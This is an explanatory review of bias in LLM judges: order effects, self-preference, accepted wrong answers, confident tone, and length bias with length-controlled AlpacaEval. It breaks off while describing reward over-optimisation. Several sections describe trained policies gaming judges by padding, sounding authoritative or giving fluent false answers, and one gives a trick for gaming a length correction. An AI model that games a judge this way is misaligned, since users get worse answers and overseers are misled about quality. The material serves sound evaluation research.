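In 2023 tests, swapping the order of two very similar answers changed GPT-4's verdict about a third of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve itself. The evidence that it favours its own style is weaker, because GPT-4 is a strong model and its answers often deserve to win. Judging each pair in both orders removes the average effect of position, but doesn't correct for any preference for its own style or stop it accepting wrong answers.

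### Answer order

To get pairs of very similar answers, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. With a shorter judge prompt that left out the usual instruction to ignore order, consistency was 62.5%, so the instruction seems to have made little difference.

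The test is hard because both answers came from the same model, and even people sometimes could not tell them apart. GPT-4 was consistent in 73.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. But two fine-tuned versions of one base model are also very similar, so researchers who compare them should expect consistency closer to 65%. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% for maths and coding to 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

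Later judges don't always favour the first response. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of 200 science articles, with each summary held to about a tenth of its article's length. With no tie option, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot in both orders on as few as 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on as many as 53%. A judge choosing at random would do so on 50%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. Rearranging a prompt can therefore reverse the bias.

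The size of the bias also varies by task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second of two summaries. Of the 908 comparisons that counted as biased, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in only one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found in *Reliability without Validity* that the same model's choices on MT-Bench were only about 4 points from an even split between the two positions.

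### Random order or both orders?

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate a judge's preference for a response from its preference for a slot. The judge's verdict becomes a score from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better), with 0 for a tie. If v₁ is the score when the policy's response comes first and v₂ the score when it comes second, then

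preference for the policy = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for the first slot = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

Suppose the judge calls the first response much better when it is the policy's, and slightly better when it is the baseline's. Then v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 1, which gives a preference of 1.5 for the first slot and 0.5 for the policy. If the judge could answer only A or B, it would pick the first response both times, so the comparison would count as a tie and the small preference for the policy would be lost. The formula is approximate because it assumes the steps between verdicts are equal.

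Random order makes the slot preference cancel out on average, but leaves each verdict as noisy as before. For the earlier example of a judge that picks the first response regardless of merit in 30% of comparisons, both methods give an expected win rate of 57% if conflicting verdicts count as half a win, but the precision differs:

| Method | Prompts | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
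| Random order | 300 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| Both orders | 300 | 600 | 2.4 points |
| Random order | 600 | 600 | 2.0 points |

Judging each pair of answers in both orders helps by removing the random noise from comparisons whose verdict depends on the order. But a researcher with plenty of prompts would gain more by using the extra judgments on new prompts. Judging both orders is better when prompts are scarce, or when the researcher wants to know how often the order changes the verdict.

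A judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others can appear unbiased on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias, but 24 of the 29 showed significant position bias when taken individually. Opposing biases could also have cancelled out in the MT-Bench averages from Norman and colleagues, which were 4.5 points away from an even split for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

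### Real differences counted as ties

Counting conflicting verdicts as ties stops a response from winning through its position alone, but it also treats two responses as equal when one may be better. In the study of science summaries, pairs whose verdicts flipped with the order were barely more alike than pairs that judges ranked consistently (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure of similarity in meaning). A flipped verdict is therefore weak evidence that two responses are equally good. But all the summaries in that study were close paraphrases, so the result may not hold for more varied responses.

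Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured how many real differences a correction for bias can erase. They found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash often favoured an answer that displayed citations, even when the content was the same. They then wrote increasingly strict prompts telling the judges to ignore such display. The ties in their study came from these stricter instructions, not from swapping the order of the answers, so the parallel is only an analogy.

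The researchers tried the prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but one answer included citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, and both called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, which the researchers meant as a stress test, the figures fell to 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%. Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher, so a check on obvious mistakes would have missed the decline.

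Some ties were reasonable, since human annotators also mostly called ties on another 100 pairs with smaller differences. A researcher who sees many ties therefore needs people to check a sample before concluding that two policies are equally good.

Several methods make verdicts less dependent on answer order. Zarei and colleagues offered judges an "Equal" option and had them assess each criterion separately before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt. This raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% at four times the cost, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

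In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders. When it contradicted itself or called a tie, three people voted instead. This focuses human effort on the closest comparisons and recovers some differences that would otherwise count as ties, but it leaves GPT-4's consistent mistakes unchecked.

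### Does GPT-4 favour its own style?

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did. Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive because they had little data and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

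GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models, so its own answers often deserved to win. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates can't show whether a judge prefers its own answers because of bias or because they are better. Comparing them with human win rates helps, but a judge might also favor answers for real strengths that people miss.

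*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own bad answer with how often it votes for another model's bad answer to the same question. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only 4 points are self-preference. The other 36 arise because the question is hard for the judge. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

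Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining bias depends on a judge recognising its own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models which recognised their own text more accurately also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that judges favour text whose wording they can easily predict (low perplexity), whoever wrote it.

Two studies from 2026 found that predictability alone explains little of judges' preference for their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges still favoured their own outputs when the comparison included only the texts they found most predictable. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On coding tasks, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. These judges checked outputs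 against a list of criteria, so the ratios don't translate directly into pairwise win rates.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant preference for familiar text after accounting for quality and for how strict each judge was. The researchers also labelled texts of similar quality as the judge's own or as another model's. The label affected the scores, but the real source had no significant effect. Pairwise prompts should therefore leave out the models' names, as they usually do, although a judge may still recognise a model's style.

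Evidence of self-preference in recent judges is also mixed. GPT-OSS-120b showed no overall self-preference in the study of science summaries, although it had written some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and the two GPT judges showed the largest effects. The Qwen models did this even though their answers were the weakest. One of them ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, so a low win rate doesn't rule out self-preference.

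### What familiar style means for fine-tuned policies

Self-preference matters less when the judge wrote neither response or both. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote both candidate answers and judged them, so self-preference gave neither an obvious advantage. It is often less of a concern in comparisons of DPO with PPO too, because both policies start from the same base model, which isn't GPT-4. If the baseline is an OpenAI model, self-preference could lower every policy's win rate without necessarily changing how the policies rank.

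This protection weakens if one policy has learned from GPT-4's writing. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 3,000 conversations, each containing at least three turns by GPT-4. Its average score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, close to the 6.00 it reached when trained on the full set of shared conversations. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The researchers concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. The gain isn't proof of bias, since the untuned model was a poor assistant and people may well prefer the new style too. But a researcher comparing this policy with one trained on human writing would need human judgments to find out how far people share GPT-4's preference for it.

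Language can also make a response more familiar to a judge. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language. They told the judges to ignore the answers' language, but when the question was in English, most still tended to favour the English answer, whether or not it was right. Perplexity explained only part of this, because language still affected the choice when both answers were equally predictable, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. On a set of prompts in several languages, a policy could therefore win more comparisons by replying in English, even where that is less helpful to the user.

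### Wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. They showed it each pair in both orders, making 20 trials, and counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge with the usual prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge, in one reply | 6 of 20 |
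| Judge with its own separate solution in view | 3 of 20 |

In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked to solve the problem separately. As a judge, it saw one answer of $115 and another of $295. It correctly worked out the three parts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to get $295 and declared the second answer correct.

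A language model predicts each word from everything already in its context, including the answers it is judging. The $295 figure was already in GPT-4's context when it wrote the total, which probably made the wrong sum more likely. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first helps less than one might expect, because the candidate answers are still in the prompt. On a question about an inequality, it copied one answer's faulty working almost word for word as its own solution, and so rejected the right answer.

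In the third method, GPT-4 first solves the problem without seeing the candidate answers. The researchers then paste its solution into the judge prompt as a reference. With so few trials, the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance, though the drop from 14 is large. The method also depends on GPT-4 solving the problem correctly, since a wrong reference could make it reject a right answer.

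Swapping the order of the answers does not catch this kind of error. GPT-4 was most consistent on maths and coding, but a judge that accepts the same wrong answer in both orders also counts as perfectly consistent. In the inequality example, the right answer was a single sentence and the wrong one had a full explanation. If that is typical, the errors will favour policies that produce long explanations.

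A fluent but false answer is often worse for the user than a clumsy true one. A judge that misses the mistake may reward the answer's clear structure and confident explanation, so a policy can win more comparisons by sounding more knowledgeable without being more accurate. Checking against a reference solution would have exposed the "7 plus 2 is 11" mistake in the DPO paper, but many requests, such as those for a travel plan or relationship advice, have no single solution. For these, a researcher can at least have someone check the factual claims in a sample of winning responses.

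Human preference labels can also hide how well a judge detects errors. Norman and colleagues compared the same judges on MT-Bench votes and on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one response is objectively correct:

| Judge | Matched human votes on MT-Bench, without ties | Chose the correct response on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |

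The three judges match human votes almost equally well, but the best scores 29 points higher than the worst at finding the correct response. A researcher who validated GPT-4o only on MT-Bench would have missed this weakness.

### Confident wording and other misleading cues

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see that a response is wrong. It is biased when something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, changes its verdict. The two need different remedies, since a reference solution can supply missing knowledge but won't necessarily stop a judge from rewarding a confident tone.

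Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures 12 biases using pairs with a human label for the better response. For biases of style, a language model added the misleading feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. The researchers then counted how many of the judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

| Judge | Position | Cited authority | Confident tone | Attractive formatting | All 12 biases |
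|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 10.2% |

The newer judges did much better than GPT-3.5, though attractive formatting still reversed more than a fifth of Claude's correct verdicts. The benchmark did not test GPT-4 or measure self-preference.

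The position figures also don't measure bias towards the second slot. The test moves the better response from the first slot to the second, so it detects only bias towards the first. A judge with a strong bias towards the second summary, like Claude Haiku 4.5, could look almost unbiased here.

Some of the reversals are probably due to instability rather than a steady pull towards the misleading feature. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. A policy that used the misleading features more often would gain a large advantage only from a lopsided shift like GPT-3.5's.

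## How much of a GPT-4 win rate comes from longer responses?

Length can account for a large part of a GPT-4 win rate, but the share varies too much to give a single figure. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when researchers asked it for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for detailed ones. A statistical correction for length shrank that gap to about ten points. But people like fuller answers too, so the correction may also remove real helpfulness, and we can't tell how much from GPT-4's verdicts alone.

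### People also prefer longer responses

How often a judge picks the longer response doesn't measure its length bias, because the longer response is sometimes better. One response to a question about visas may be longer because it mentions a document that the other omits, or because it says everything twice, and a judge should prefer it only in the first case. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues took it as a good sign that simulated annotators preferred the longer response about as often as crowdworkers did (64% and 62% of the time).

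Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's preferences with people's on Anthropic's dialogue data, the source of the DPO paper's dialogue test. GPT-4 often agreed with annotators when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern more strongly.

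That gap in agreement suggests length bias but doesn't prove it, because part of it would appear even with an unbiased judge. Suppose the longer response really is better in 70% of pairs, and an annotator and a judge each pick the better response 80% of the time, whatever its length. They would agree on 74% of the pairs where the annotator chose the longer response, but on only 58% of those where the annotator chose the shorter one, because a larger share of those choices are the annotator's mistakes.

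### A test with padded lists

Zheng and colleagues tried to make answers longer without changing their content. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made each point twice. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 2 of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%).

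GPT-4's low failure rate understates the problem. The test used only 23 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 28%. It also padded them by repeating list items, which is an obvious fault, whereas most long responses add examples, caveats and explanations that at least look useful.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of padding on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4. The model penalised obvious filler, but when the extra words sounded authoritative and added no content, it preferred the longer answer in every pair.

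### Asking the same model for more or less detail

By 2024 the AlpacaEval leaderboard used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, on the same 805 instructions as AlpacaFarm. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as they could without leaving out necessary information.

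GPT-4 Turbo's standard responses are the baseline, so their win rate is 50% by definition. Its concise responses won 22.9% of the time and its detailed ones 64.3%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its standard length. That gain of almost nine points came from one line in a prompt, and it is larger than many of the differences that researchers report between fine-tuning methods, which can also lengthen responses.

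### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a policy's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the policy) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms are:

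- The model term, θ, is the judge's general preference for the policy over the baseline. Each policy has one.
- The length term is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the policy's response length minus the baseline's on that instruction, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones.
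- The instruction term is ψ × γ, where γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline and ψ is how much the policy's results depend on that difficulty.

The researchers estimated γ once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each policy separately, so adding a new policy doesn't change the old scores. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero, calculated the predicted probability for each instruction and averaged the results.

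Suppose a policy has a model term of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and

raw: logistic(0.2 + 0.61) ≈ 69%

corrected: logistic(0.2) ≈ 55%

Length accounts for 14 of the policy's 19 points above 50%. If the response were two standard deviations longer, the length term would rise only to 0.77.

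The regression estimates φ by comparing a policy's results when its response is much longer than the baseline's with its results when it isn't. If every response were longer by about the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of a better model.

The method also needs a safeguard against cheating. Someone could cut a model's bad responses to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's responses, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which brought the corrected figure down to 12.2%, still above the raw rate.

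### What the correction changed

The correction made win rates much less sensitive to a request for more or less detail:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
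| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Mixtral's corrected win rate barely changes, while Claude 2.1's still varies by 12 points. The remaining variation may reflect a real difference in helpfulness rather than bias, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something the user needed.

The correction also changed comparisons between models. A version of Mistral that the company Snorkel trained with DPO generated 16 responses and kept the best. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, 19 points above that of the June 2023 GPT-4. Compared with the baseline's responses, its responses were 28% longer on average and GPT-4's were 44% shorter. After correction, the win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% for Snorkel's model and 30.2% for GPT-4.

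Correcting for length with a regression raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is weak, with a p-value of 0.07 against the usual threshold of 0.05, so it may depend on which models were in the sample. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter responses, reached 0.95. It was also much easier to game, because cutting bad responses short raised the win rate by 41 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

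Length also affects Chatbot Arena's human ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the regression behind that ranking. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times the largest coefficient for a formatting feature, and controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th. Dubois and colleagues used a version of the ranking without this control as their standard. If the rise to 0.98 is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Arena voters did, but not that the voters ignored it.

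### When length carries quality

Setting the length term to zero treats the whole effect of length as bias. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the aim is to match people. By that standard, a judge should respond to length as much as people do, and the correction should remove only the effect beyond that.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how much people respond to length. They had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4 Turbo's responses under three prompts with AlpacaEval's usual baseline. The third prompt asked for relevant and logical answers as well as detailed ones.

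| GPT-4 Turbo's prompt | Human win rate | Raw GPT-4 win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

People reacted to length about as strongly as GPT-4 did. Going from concise to detailed responses raised the human win rate by 51 points and GPT-4's by 50. GPT-4's raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones, while the corrected rates were 7 to 24 points off. When the researchers repeated the test with responses from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the raw rate was again closer to the human rate in every case.

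The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the correction, which predicts what would happen if the responses were equally long, because the people in this study saw responses of different lengths. Still, a researcher who reads a corrected win rate as an estimate of what users would choose could be badly wrong, especially about very short responses.

Hu and colleagues matched lengths before judging. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five baseline responses to each instruction, one in each length band from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each policy's response with the baseline in the same band. GPT-4's win rates then came within about a point of the human ones. The bands are wide, though. The shortest baselines averaged 146 words, so a 50-word response would still be compared with one almost three times as long.

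These baselines also show that GPT-4 Turbo doesn't reward length without limit. Against the standard responses, which averaged 364 words, they had these win rates:

| Average length of response | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Another option is to make the policies write to the same length. In their November 2026 study of science summaries, Zarei and colleagues asked for a set number of words, but first drafts often missed the target. The longer draft won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers had a program count the words and send each summary back until it was within 10% of the target, the longer summary's share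 fell to 57%. Fixing the length suits summaries, but with open questions it would hide how well a policy decides how much to say, which is part of being helpful.

### Why more verdicts don't settle the question

Xu and colleagues proved in July 2026 that if each response has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, no number of comparisons is enough to determine how much of a judge's preference is quality and how much is length bias. In their model, the judge's preference depends on the difference in quality between two responses plus the bias multiplied by their difference in length.

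Return to the long response that wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to a total preference of 0.81. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Difference in quality | Length bias | Total | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 69% |
| −0.20 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 69% |

In the first case, the long response is slightly better and the judge is biased. In the second, it is much better and the judge is fair. In the third, it is worse. More generally, for any number of responses, raising the quality of each in proportion to its length and lowering the bias to match leaves every prediction the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that changing the bias estimate did not affect how well the model fitted, and that using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

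Software can still estimate length bias, but the estimate depends on an assumption built into the statistical model, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Measuring position bias doesn't require this assumption, because a researcher can show GPT-4 the same two responses in both orders, whereas changing a response's length means rewriting it.

The proof doesn't apply directly to AlpacaEval's correction, which gives each policy one quality term for all 805 responses instead of a separate term for each response. The regression can therefore compare a policy's longer responses with its shorter ones, but it relies on the assumption that the longer ones aren't better. If a policy's responses are longer where it has more knowledge, that assumption fails, and the regression would count some of the effect of that knowledge as length bias.

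Whether correcting for length helps depends on how closely length tracks quality in the data. On one adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13% according to the human labels. When Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, agreement rose from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores. There, a correction made without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

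### Anchor labels and paired renderings

One way Xu and colleagues suggest getting the missing information is to collect a small set of trusted labels, which they call anchors, from people or a much stronger judge. The researcher applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

They tested this rule on 60 sets of responses, drawing the anchors 100 times for each. With ten or more anchors, the rule never switched on the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, though with only 60 sets, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 6%. Where the correction would have helped, the rule switched it on only 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% with forty.

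The other way is to write the same content twice, once briefly and once at length. Both versions have the same quality, so any preference between them is bias. Suppose a judge with no position bias prefers the longer version 65% of the time. Its length bias is then ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. Subtracting that from the total of 0.81 in the earlier example leaves 0.19 for quality, or a corrected win rate of about 55%. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these pairs provide more evidence about the bias as their number grows.

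*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used similar rewrites to test reward models. One model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a longer, wrong one at 4.66. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, even a leading reward model picked the right answer only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Paired rewrites measure length bias only if the extra words are worthless. Xu and colleagues could ensure this because they built their answers from true and false statements and added empty phrases. In an ordinary chatbot response, the extra words may be an example that makes an idea clear to a beginner. A researcher who calls a preference for the longer version bias is assuming what users want, and would need people to compare the two versions to find out.

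### How much length do people want?

People seem to prefer longer responses in everyday chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes by users of the company's chat application, who compared two models' responses during their own conversations. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Better models may also write longer responses, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

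*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length on practising lawyers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document was almost always longer. In 300 comparisons, 12 lawyers chose the best version over a weaker one 70.3% of the time. The model then wrote new weaker versions that were longer than the best ones by about as much as the old weaker versions had been shorter. The same lawyers chose the best version over these 43.7% of the time.

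If the effect of length exactly reversed between the two comparisons, the best version would win 57% of the time at equal length, which is the average of the two results. Quality would then account for 7 points above 50%, and length for another 13 in the original comparison. This split is very uncertain, because the interval for quality runs from about 1 to 13 points. Yang and colleagues also point out that the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so the experiment doesn't show that experts were wrong to respond strongly to something that comes with length.

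Studies disagree about whether model judges favor longer responses more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for humans. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which tested text in several languages with responses of up to 300 words, found humans slightly more biased than the models. Researchers therefore can't apply one figure for human length bias to every task.

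People comparing responses may also choose one that isn't the most helpful to them. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) looked at what students wrote after an AI tutor's reply. Longer replies were associated with lower understanding and more renewed confusion, while concrete elaboration was associated with higher understanding even after accounting for length. The researchers didn't vary the length themselves, so students who were more confused to begin with may have received longer replies.

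## Why is the judge least dependable on policies trained to please?

Preference training pushes a policy towards whatever its raters prefer or its reward model scores highly, including features that only suggest quality, such as detail or a confident tone. Once a policy always produces those features, they no longer distinguish its good responses from its bad ones. An agreement rate measured on older models then overstates how well GPT-4 judges the new one. The problem is worse if GPT-4 or a related model also supplied the training data. In a 2023 experiment, win rates kept rising when GPT-4 provided both the labels and the verdicts, but rose and then fell when people provided both.

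### When a sign of quality stops working

Two fine-tuned versions of one model know much the same facts and differ mostly in how they write. Dubois and colleagues found that their SFT policy's responses averaged 278 characters, and that 40 steps of PPO on human preferences raised the average to 683. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT policy answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO policy gave a short history with many centuries, rulers and wars, and wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. Such detail usually comes from a writer who knows the subject, but here training added detail without making it reliable.

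Suppose a judge can't check facts and goes by names and dates instead. One response in each pair is better, and a policy and its baseline each supply it half the time. At first, 80% of better responses contain names and dates, and 30% of worse ones do. The judge picks the response that has them, and guesses if both or neither do. Then training teaches the policy to put them in 95% of its responses, good or bad, while the baseline stays the same:

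| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's better responses with names and dates | 80% | 95% |
| Policy's worse responses with names and dates | 30% | 95% |
| Comparisons the judge gets right | 75% | 62.5% |
| Policy's win rate according to the judge | 50% | 70% |
| Policy's true win rate | 50% | 50% |

Most of the judge's errors now favour the policy, so they no longer cancel out. A researcher who had measured 75% agreement beforehand would still read the 70% win rate as a large improvement. Controlling for length would not remove this bias in the judge's errors if the responses stayed the same length.

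Zhang and colleagues produced a similar gap between a score and the quality it was meant to measure. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained a 7-billion-parameter one on its preferences, after deliberately making some of the labels wrong. The smaller model matched held-out labels 69% of the time for dialogue and 76% for summaries. They then used PPO to train a policy to maximise the smaller model's score. That score kept rising, but the larger model's score eventually fell. They had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to make the effect as strong as possible.

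Judges can also lose accuracy simply because the models they judge change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges fine-tuned on responses from one generation of models. Most had trouble with responses from newer models, while responses from older models were relatively easy to judge. The result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned on any such set. But checking GPT-4 against humans has the same weakness, because agreement on six chatbots from 2023 is indirect evidence about a policy trained this year.

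A judge that scores well on a fixed test may still work poorly in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that judges' agreement with a reference judge did not predict how well they worked in training. They also found that some of the resulting policies scored highly with GPT-4.1 without helping users.

### The rise and fall of a proxy score

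Over-optimisation begins at the point where raising a proxy score starts to lower the quality it stands for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. For reinforcement learning, the true gain follows this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the starting model.

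*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. A researcher therefore can't reuse a stopping point found on another dataset, and has to find the peak with a judge that can detect the decline after it.

### AlpacaFarm's experiment

Dubois and colleagues tested whether simulated annotators would show the same decline as human ones. They collected preferences between pairs of responses from their SFT policy and trained a reward model on them. Then they optimised against that reward model with increasing force, using more PPO steps, more samples for best-of-n, or more samples for expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on the best-of-n responses. They measured win rates against Davinci003 along the way, and did all this with three sources of preferences:

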